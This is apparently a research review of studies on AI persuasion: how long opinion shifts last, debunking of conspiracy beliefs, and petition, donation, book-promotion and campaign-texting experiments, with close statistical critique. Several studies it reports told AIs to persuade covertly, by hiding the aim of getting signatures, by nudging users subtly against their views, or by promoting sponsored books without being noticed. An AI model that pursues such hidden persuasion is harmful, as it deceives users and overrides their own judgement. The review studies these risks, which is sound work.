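Some short follow-ups have found almost no fading, though none of them measured opinions on policy. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people readier to accept that their own beliefs might be wrong, and 102% of the effect remained after 14 days. But the confidence interval for the change over those 14 days runs from a loss of about half the effect to a gain of about half, so the effect may have faded or grown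 substantially. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed that follow-up.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid about 2,900 people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable chatbot initially shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

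In the British experiment, conversations with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points. A month later, 36% of the effect remained for one conversation and 42% for another, or about 4 points.

Lin and colleagues went back to their American voters more than a month after the conversations and reported that slightly more than a third of the effect on candidate preference persisted. Vargiu and Nai cite this result against the criticism that the first shifts were volatile. However, "a third" is not a retention in the sense defined above. If t₀, t₁ and t₂ are a person's ratings before the conversation, right after it and a month later, the researchers fitted this equation:

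t₂ − t₀ = a + b × (t₁ − t₀) + c × t₀

They found that b was 0.34. It would be 1 if everyone kept all of their initial change, and 0 if the later change was unrelated to the initial one. The researchers chose this method in advance because it is better at detecting a small remaining effect. In their simulations, it gave a significant result 85% of the time, while directly comparing the two groups did so 41% of the time.

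The weakness of the method is that b can be positive even if the AI persuades nobody. Suppose a voter whose real preference is 50 carelessly clicks 45 the first time, then gives 50 after the conversation and 50 a month later. The equation treats this as a five-point change that lasted in full. If nobody's opinion ever changed and all three ratings contained the same amount of random error, the result would be:

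b = V ÷ (2V + N)

V is the variance of people's real opinions, and N is the variance of the error. If N is a tenth of V, b is 0.48, higher than the figure the researchers found. Their simulations can't rule this out because they include no random error in the first two ratings.

A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26% of the effect remained, about 0.8 of a point, which was not significantly different from zero. The results for vote choice show how erratic such ratios can be. The effect on stated intention to vote for Harris fell from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97, a retention of 97%, while the effect for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04, a retention of 2%. Arguments for Harris are unlikely to last fifty times as well as arguments for Trump. The margin of error at follow-up was about 2.5 points, so both ratios could be mostly noise.

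### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) make the strongest claim of lasting change, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a statement, and participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else with the AI. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second.

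The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 20%, is relative to people's initial belief, so a rating of 80 would drop to about 64. It is not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, meaning they came to think their theory was probably false, compared with 2% of the control group.

Costello and colleagues re-surveyed people from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months. Both times, they found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

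In mid-2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a warning to readers but not a retraction. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code applied participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The researchers supplied corrected results, which they say match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating these results when it published the notice.

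Other experiments support the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the AI also reduced belief when people thought it was human. The typical effect may be smaller than in the 2024 study, since Velez and colleagues cite an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in that study's experiments. The evidence that the effect lasts two months still comes mainly from the 2024 study.

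### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people from their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. The median time since the conversations was ten months for the experiments with laypeople and debaters, and five months for the one with canvassers. The table compares the same conversations at both dates, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| | Right after | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
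| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

(Dividing 1.9 by 12.9 gives 15%, so the published 14% presumably comes from unrounded figures.)

AI went from being nearly twice as persuasive as the human persuaders to almost five times as persuasive, even though its effect fell by 11 of its 13 points. The later ratio means very little because it divides by the human persuaders' effect of 0.4 points, which could easily be zero. If that effect were 0.2 points, AI would be more than nine times as persuasive.

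The retention figures have the same problem. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a rough range of 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for human persuaders. A negative retention would mean that people ended up slightly further from the persuader's position than the control group. If human persuaders had also retained 14%, their effect at the follow-up would have been 1.0 point and AI's lead about 0.9, both of which are inside their intervals. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that AI was still ahead, but weak evidence that its effects fade more slowly than those of human persuaders.

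AI's lead is clearly above zero even though the human effect is not, because the lead is estimated more precisely than either effect on its own. Both effects use the same control group, so if that group's average is off by a point, both effects are off by a point in the same direction. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels this error.

The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that change without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up found no sign of faster fading, but its ranges were so wide that it could have missed a moderate difference.

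Dropout is a bigger concern here than in the shorter studies. Of the 4,055 persuadees in the three attitude experiments, 2,782 answered the follow-up, so nearly a third were missing. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and AI still had a lead after the researchers adjusted for who had left. But if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their old opinion, AI's remaining effect would be only about 1.3 points.

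The researchers also did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publicly record a plan for it beforehand. They reused the statistical models from their preregistered experiments, which left them less freedom to choose an analysis that gave a favorable result. A preregistered repeat would still be reassuring, because the interval for the effect starts at only 0.4.

People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. AI's lead was 1.4% of the bonus, with an interval from −2.2% to 5.0%, which excludes anything close to its original lead of 14.7%. The charity still keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades.

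### Do human conversations last longer?

Some canvassing has had effects that lasted for months. In David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), canvassers in South Florida spoke to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and encouraged them to see things from transgender people's perspective. In a trial of 501 voters, these conversations reduced prejudice, and the reduction was still present three months later.

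This doesn't contradict the near-zero result for human persuaders in the comparison with AI, because an effect can last three months and disappear within five to ten months. The conversations in the later study were also typed instead of face to face, and its professional canvassers had mostly fundraising experience. To test whether AI persuasion lasts longer than good canvassing, a study would have to track the effects of both on the same topic for the same length of time.

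An AI can also imitate the canvassers' method, known as deep canvassing. In the British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models told to do this were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. That comparison used opinions measured right after the conversation. A method that changes opinions less at first could still have the larger effect three months later if the change fades more slowly.

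### Why might a corrected belief last?

The reduction in belief in conspiracy theories showed no sign of fading over two months, while opinions on British policy lost around 60% of their shift in one month. This may be because a false belief depends on particular claims, while a policy preference depends more on how someone weighs competing considerations. If a man thinks a photograph proves that the moon landing was staged, and an AI explains the shadows in it, he may never find the photograph convincing again. A woman who hears a good argument for higher fuel taxes still has to pay for fuel, and she may keep hearing arguments against the taxes from her friends and in her favourite newspaper.

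Experiments support part of this explanation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied the debunking conversation with 2,193 people to see which parts mattered. The AI was still effective when they announced its aim, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only forbidding it to use facts and reasoning made it much less effective.

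But the AIs in the policy experiments also relied on facts, and the changes they produced still faded, so facts alone can't make a change last. The difference might come from the setting. People in the conspiracy studies chose which belief to discuss and wrote down their reasons for it, and the AI answered those reasons. They may have thought harder about the topic than people who discussed a policy the researchers had picked.

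The wording of the statement people rated could also matter. In the 2024 study, the statement often included the participant's own evidence, so people might have lowered their rating because they doubted that evidence, even if they still believed the theory. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving the evidence out of the statement, and belief still fell. That answers the objection for the immediate effect but not for the effect after two months. Researchers could settle more of this by asking people to name both a factual belief and a policy view, randomly choosing which one the AI argues against, and surveying everyone again on the same date.

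### Would repeated conversations help?

An effect that fades could still matter if people talk to the AI again. Suppose each monthly conversation adds g points, and a share r of the total remains by the next month. After many months, the effect right after a conversation would settle at:

g ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation added 10 points and 40% of the effect lasted until the next, roughly as in the British experiment, the effect would eventually reach 16.7 points after each conversation and fall to 6.7 before the next. This assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. If people have already heard the best arguments, later conversations may add much less, or only restore what they have forgotten.

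The best evidence on repetition comes from the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot was told to argue subtly against the user's view on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time. People whose earlier chats had offered the most chances to raise the subject saw more than twice as many of the arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

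This is decent evidence that brief, repeated mentions achieve little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of repeated long conversations. Four in ten people in the persuaded group never saw an argument about basic income. Those who did saw a median of 54 words mentioning it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Results from the same experiment weakly suggest that small effects fade within days. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. The researchers warn against reading these figures as causal, since people who happened to discuss money the day before may differ from everyone else.

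Repeated AI conversations can also fail to teach a lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), an AI corrected people's mistaken judgements during each of four weekly sessions, but their unassisted accuracy fell over the four weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from 770 Italians who each had persuasive AI conversations in four waves, which could show whether repetition affects opinions differently.

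### Which claims survive?

None of the main persuasion studies re-surveyed everyone after exactly one day, and none of those on policy did so at two months. We can estimate the missing values from results at earlier and later dates. If the effect on policy opinions kept shrinking by 60% every month, only about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, far below the 14% that researchers found. The studies used different models and people, but the fading probably slows after the first few weeks. A reasonable guess is therefore that 14% to 40% of the effect remains at two months.

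| Claim | One day | Two months | Ten months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shifts opinions on policy | Very likely | Likely, at well under half strength | Yes, by about 2 points |
| AI shifts them more than skilled humans do | Very likely | Likely | Yes, by about 1.5 points |
| AI reduces belief in a conspiracy theory | Yes, since the effect held at ten days | Yes, but mainly on the evidence of one study | Unknown |

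Some people in the "ten months" column answered after only five months. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election can largely ignore that column, but a group trying to change public opinion about a policy across a country should probably plan on the 2-point change it shows.

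## Do people act on what an AI has persuaded them of?

An opinion that fades within months can still matter if its holder acts on it first, for example by signing a petition. Politeness is also less likely to explain an action than a change in a rating, because raising a rating from 50 to 60 commits a person to nothing, while signing a petition means giving a real campaign their name and email address.

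### Signing real petitions

The main evidence comes from two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026 by researchers who also worked on the comparison with expert persuaders. Software assigned each participant one of eight causes, such as electoral reform, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, each with a real petition run by an organisation such as Liberty or the Woodland Trust. Participants rated their support for the petition from 1 to 7, chatted with an AI, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the AI to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in an active control group and instead chatted about subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

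Every participant could then sign the petition in a window inside the survey. If they entered a name and email address, the software sent these to the petition's website. The researchers could therefore count signatures as people submitted them, instead of relying on people to say that they had signed or would sign. They did not store the names, so a few may have been false.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, two new causes and prompts designed to produce action, so we can't tell which of these caused the larger increase. The first experiment also let people donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the AI had a sizeable effect on donations too.

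These figures include the effect of being encouraged to sign at all. People in the control group saw the same window, but nobody had spent several minutes encouraging them to sign. A friendly human canvasser might also have raised signing. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the AI would have done better than a person.

### Do the best ways to change minds also get people to act?

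For their central finding, the researchers compared the effect of each version of the AI persuader on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation (r) between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second. An r of 1 would mean that the versions that changed opinions most also raised signing most, in exact proportion, and an r of 0 would mean there was no linear relationship.

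The eight conditions in the second experiment used different persuasion strategies. One AI tried to stir up empathy and outrage, and another helped people plan when and how they would act. A third told people that they were the sort who live by their values, a fourth led them from small commitments to larger ones, and a fifth asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. The sixth gave information about the issue, and the seventh gave information about what one person's action achieves. The last AI could use any of these strategies.

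Information-heavy prompts did best at changing opinions and worst at producing signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who were not yet convinced, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. The researchers concluded that changing a mind and prompting an action are probably separate processes, and that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to the real-world effects of AI persuasion.

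If they are right, this is a serious problem for the field, because most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions. But the evidence for the broad conclusion is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants.

### How much can eight strategies show?

For this question, the sample size is the number of conditions, not the number of people. A standard way to find a 95% confidence interval for a correlation is to convert r to another scale, where n is the number of conditions:

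z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

interval for z = z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

Converted back, the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both experiments are therefore compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one.

Chance variation makes this worse. In the second experiment, each strategy had about 1,000 participants, and the strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, a spread of 7.5 points. If roughly half of the participants signed (an assumption for this example), the share signing in each group would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Eight equally good strategies would then typically differ by around 4.5 points from best to worst through luck alone. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but luck could account for a good part of them.

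Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

expected r = true r × √(a × b)

Here a and b are the shares of the variation in each measure that reflect real differences rather than noise. If both were 60%, a true correlation of 0.7 would give a measured correlation of about 0.42 on average. With only eight strategies, the measured correlation could easily be 0.18.

The narrow range also limits what the correlation can show, because all eight strategies were serious attempts at persuasion. A weak strategy would probably have had little effect on either opinions or signing, and including one would have raised the correlation. The finding therefore concerns which good strategy is best, and doesn't show that people act without regard to what they think.

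Older research also points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Stated intentions were an especially good guide to which message would change behaviour. These studies are much better evidence about the general pattern than two correlations across a handful of prompts, though they don't settle whether it holds for conversations with AI.

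Both results could still be right if messages usually have similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but issue information is one of the exceptions. The petition experiments tested this possible exception more directly, because they randomly assigned people to the strategies. They are decent evidence that an AI that is good at changing opinions with facts isn't necessarily as good at collecting signatures.

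### Did the same people change their minds and sign?

A correlation across conditions cannot show whether the people an AI persuaded are the ones who acted. Suppose all eight strategies had raised support by one step and signing by 20 percentage points. There would be no differences between strategies to correlate, yet the people who signed because of the AI might still be the ones whose opinions it had changed.

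The split between supporters and the unconvinced seems to offer better evidence about individuals, but the rating scale could have produced part of it. In the first experiment, the researchers classed people as prior supporters if their rating was above 5 out of 7, so those people had very little room to move up.

Imagine that enthusiasm for a cause can rise past the top of the scale, that people sign once theirs passes 7.5, and that a conversation raises everyone's enthusiasm by one point:

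| | Enthusiasm | Rating out of 7 | Signs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | No |
| Mild supporter | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 | No |
| Firm supporter | 7 → 8 | 7 → 7 | Yes |

The sceptic and the mild supporter change their ratings but don't sign, and the firm supporter signs without changing their rating. A researcher would find an effect on opinions in one group and an effect on behaviour in another, even though the same thing had happened to all three. The real split may still reflect two separate processes, but it doesn't prove that it does. A better test would use a scale with more room at the top, such as one asking how much time someone would give to the cause.

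Political campaigners call the two effects persuasion, which is winning over opponents and the undecided, and mobilisation, which is getting existing supporters to act. In these terms, the AI mostly mobilised people to sign. People who disagree about whether it persuaded the signers or only mobilised them may still agree about who signed.

The distinction matters more for some purposes than others. A petition organiser wants signatures and has little reason to care whether the signers changed their minds or already agreed. A referendum campaign that needs a majority but has the support of 40% of voters may need to change minds as well as get its supporters to vote.

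### Raising money against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best comparison between AI and people on a behavioural outcome. In their fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023, so the canvassers were familiar with the cause. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, the people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

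For this task, the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve instead of relying on facts about the issue, as it had before. This method had worked well in the petition experiments.

People who talked to the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than people who talked to a canvasser, according to the November 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version reported a difference of 10.8 pence (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). In that version, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence.

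The paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the interval for the canvassers' effect in the earlier version ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence.

The earlier version also reports that the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and that the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. The first figure compares randomly assigned groups, but the second compares only those who chose to give, and the AI may have attracted a different kind of donor.

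After the conversations, the people being persuaded rated their partner on seven methods of encouraging donations, such as helping them plan to give or building their commitment step by step. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, though the researchers had told it to use only one. It may have used more than one, but people who enjoy a conversation often rate everything about it more highly.

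### Would the lead survive higher stakes?

Linch objects that the paper "overstates its own results substantially", because the donations were fractions of a pound and larger decisions may work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the donation as low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring gifts.

The experiment was very different from ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. In the experiment, nobody could give more than £1, and the money was a bonus they had just received. If experienced canvassers are particularly good at securing large gifts, an experiment with a £1 limit could not detect it.

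Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used even lower stakes. They showed Americans six charity appeals and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the appeals. Students with training in behavioural science wrote the others in the first experiment, and ordinary people competing for a reward wrote them in the second. The AI's appeals raised more money in both experiments, but the absolute differences were small. All the appeals had a limit of 280 characters, so longer text cannot explain the AI's advantage.

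AI did worse than people at debt collection, which involves larger sums. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to late borrowers at a Chinese consumer lender. In a randomised experiment, either an AI or a human made the calls for the first few days, and then humans took over every case. By the fifth day, AI had collected less than humans, by 12% of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 0.8% by day 30 but had barely narrowed further 11 months later.

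On the first answered call, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may not feel binding. The AI was a voice system from around 2021, so its results are a poor guide to how current models would perform, although better speech might not help much if people feel no duty towards a machine. The donation experiment can't be used to test this explanation, because the researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was an AI.

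The kind of action seems to matter as well as its cost. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field experiment, published by Luo and colleagues in 2019, in which chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient human workers did when customers did not know they were talking to chatbots. Telling customers this at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Those customers were considering an attractive offer, while the late borrowers had to pay money they already owed.

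### Choosing a product and paying for it

In a shopping task, the same AI conversations can look very persuasive or have no clear effect, depending on which action is measured. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, while others talked to an AI. The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book.

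| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
| --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| AI instructed to promote sponsored books without being noticed | 40.7% |

Chatting with an AI made little difference by itself, but telling the AI to promote certain books made a large difference. The effect was smaller when the researchers added labels, though that drop could be due to chance.

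Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The AI therefore changed which book people chose without making them clearly more willing to give up money for it. The researchers had predicted that the chatbots would increase this "sales rate". They interpret the lack of a clear difference as a sign of real conviction, since people who felt pushed into a choice should have dropped it readily. That is plausible, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to books that cost $7.40 on average, so few people felt strongly about their choice. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose AI had promoted books.

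If people kept sponsored and other books at the same rate of 35%, about 21% of those who talked to the promoting AI would keep a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who used the search page. The sponsoring publisher would sell more books, but a shop that earned the same on every book would gain nothing, because total sales would not change. The experiment had no human salesperson, so it can't show whether AI sells better than people do.

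### What changes with the measure?

The best strategy appears to change with the outcome. Giving facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but poorly for getting signatures. In the bookshop study, Salvi and colleagues found that the AI's success was most strongly associated with criticising the other books or describing them flatly. The AI chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these tactics may not have caused its success.

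Ratings of persuasiveness can also rise while action falls. When the petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in 2023, Australia received it ten weeks later than the United States, Britain and Canada. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect by comparing how petitions changed in each place. Readers rated petitions written with access to the tool as considerably more persuasive, but the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points, with an interval from 1.55 to 7.74. The tool also made petitions more alike, which may have made each one easier to ignore.

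Anyone testing whether an AI could push people into harmful actions should therefore not rely on the prompt that best changes attitudes. The petition researchers report that all eight strategies for prompting action beat the best strategy for changing attitudes. That strategy, issue information, was itself one of the eight, so the comparison was presumably with the first experiment. Because that experiment used different models and causes, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

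AI's lead over people has been more stable. Current models beat the professional canvassers at both changing opinions and raising small donations, although the lead in donations was no longer detectable months later. But what explains AI's lead in changing opinions may not explain its lead in prompting action. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the advantage on opinions mainly to the number of claims AI makes, while the petition experiments found no sign that information drives action. Slowing the AI to human speed eliminated its lead over coached debaters, but nobody has yet tried the same test with donations. If a slower AI still raised more money than the canvassers, its advantage at prompting action would have to come from something other than how much it writes.

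## Do the effects found in studies appear in elections and influence campaigns?

Everyone who signed a petition or gave to charity in those experiments had already agreed to take part in a study. A campaign has to find its own audience, and most of the people it contacts never answer. Its lasting influence depends on four numbers:

people persuaded = people targeted × share who engage × effect per conversation × retention

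Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, a rate one American campaign reported in 2026. Assume, for the sake of the example, that a tenth of those who reply change their minds. We can use 14% for retention, the share of AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in the comparison with expert persuaders.

| | Text campaign | Paid study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People targeted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
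| People who engage | 1,700 | 100,000 |
| People who change their minds (a tenth, assumed) | 170 | 10,000 |
| People whose change lasts for months | about 24 | 1,400 |

The AI and the conversation are the same in both columns, but nearly sixty times as many people are persuaded in the paid study. The last row is a rough estimate because 14% is the share of the average shift in ratings that remained, and the share of converts who stay converted could be different. That row doesn't apply to a campaign that texts people the day before they vote.

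The assumption that a tenth of people change their minds has to hold for those who reply, and they may be unusual. Hardly any will change their minds if most are loyal supporters asking where to vote or opponents sending insults, but more than a tenth might if most are undecided and have a question about the candidate.

### Is reach more important than skill?

In the formula, doubling the share of people who engage has the same result as doubling the effect per conversation. Ben Tappin, who worked on the comparison with expert persuaders, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness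 will therefore usually have more influence than a very persuasive message that few people see.

The comparison with experts fits this argument. Right after the conversations, AI's effect was less than twice that of the human experts, and a campaign could get the same improvement by raising its reply rate from 1.7% to about 3%.

AI can also let a campaign hold more conversations, though this is useful only if enough voters want to talk. A professional canvasser may have about 10,000 conversations in a career, while CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that AI texting systems can hold thousands in a day.

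Simon accepts that AI makes persuasion "dirt cheap" in principle, since a campaign needs fewer people to do it. But he expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit AI's influence, for good causes as well as bad ones. A health service with an excellent chatbot for helping people quit smoking would still have to get smokers to open it.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and that most people will continue to consume little political news. They expect AI to have larger effects elsewhere, for instance by letting groups with few resources produce content and monitor people in ways they could not previously afford. But production is cheaper for everyone, so each group's messages also face more competition for attention.

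Part of this disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch and Tappin could agree on all four numbers in the formula and still describe the same AI differently. Linch counts "attention hijacking" as a kind of persuasion, so by that definition an AI that nobody answers is a worse persuader. Tappin separates exposure from persuasiveness, so the same AI could be an excellent persuader with a small audience.

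### What does a persuaded voter cost?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both reaching and persuading people. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the 2026 experiments by some of the same researchers, newer models did better than advertisements. The 2025 study also estimated the cost of getting people to watch a video or talk to a chatbot outside a survey.

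They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot. One advertisement on Meta's platforms invited people to chat without pay. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Another Meta advertisement offered people $1 to chat. They also recruited people through the survey site Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
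| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without payment | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |

The published version gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, according to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). A "persuaded voter" here means one extra supporter of a policy about a month later, and the researchers did not observe anyone's vote.

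The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers discounted only the video's effect. In the survey, both the video and the chatbot raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers assumed that the video would have only 1% of that effect as a YouTube advertisement, because ordinary viewers pay less attention, but that the chatbot would have its full effect.

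The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 academics and campaign professionals. Their median guess was 14%, which has nothing to do with the 14% retention in the earlier example. If d is the share of the survey effect that survives outside the survey, an advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is:

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × d) = $1 ÷ d

At the median guess, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The chatbots are cheaper only if d is below about 1.4% to 2.1%, depending on how the campaign finds people to talk to the chatbots. The researchers also used a high advertising price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals had given them for the 2024 election, even though they had figures from Google of $2.70 to $8.10.

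Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise. Assumptions that favour the chatbot make sense when checking whether it could be dangerous, but they make the comparison of $48 with $100 poor evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper. The chatbot's effect is probably also smaller outside a survey. The researchers compared transcripts and found that participants recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. This supports Tadepalli's suspicion that study volunteers are easier to persuade than other people, although the Meta groups were small.

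The researchers were more worried about scale than about price. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. If 130 million Americans saw the advertisement and the same share wrote at least two messages, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific had around 110,000 active American users, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

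### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Several American campaigns used AI to text voters in 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes one of the larger efforts. To support the liberal judge Chris Taylor, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages invited them to ask a "virtual assistant" questions, and over 10,000 responded.

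In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, gave higher reply rates of 5% to 10%, and said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if each voter received several texts, or if the firm doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

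Tadepalli reports that the 1.7% in the earlier example comes from a campaign that spoke to CBS News. Between 10% and 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

| Attempt | People or texts | Response | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
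| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 payment | 8,253 people | 102 wrote to the chatbot | 1.2% |

These figures are good evidence that few people answer, but they don't measure AI's skill. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over when someone replies. So a voter who ignores the first text has usually not seen anything the AI wrote.

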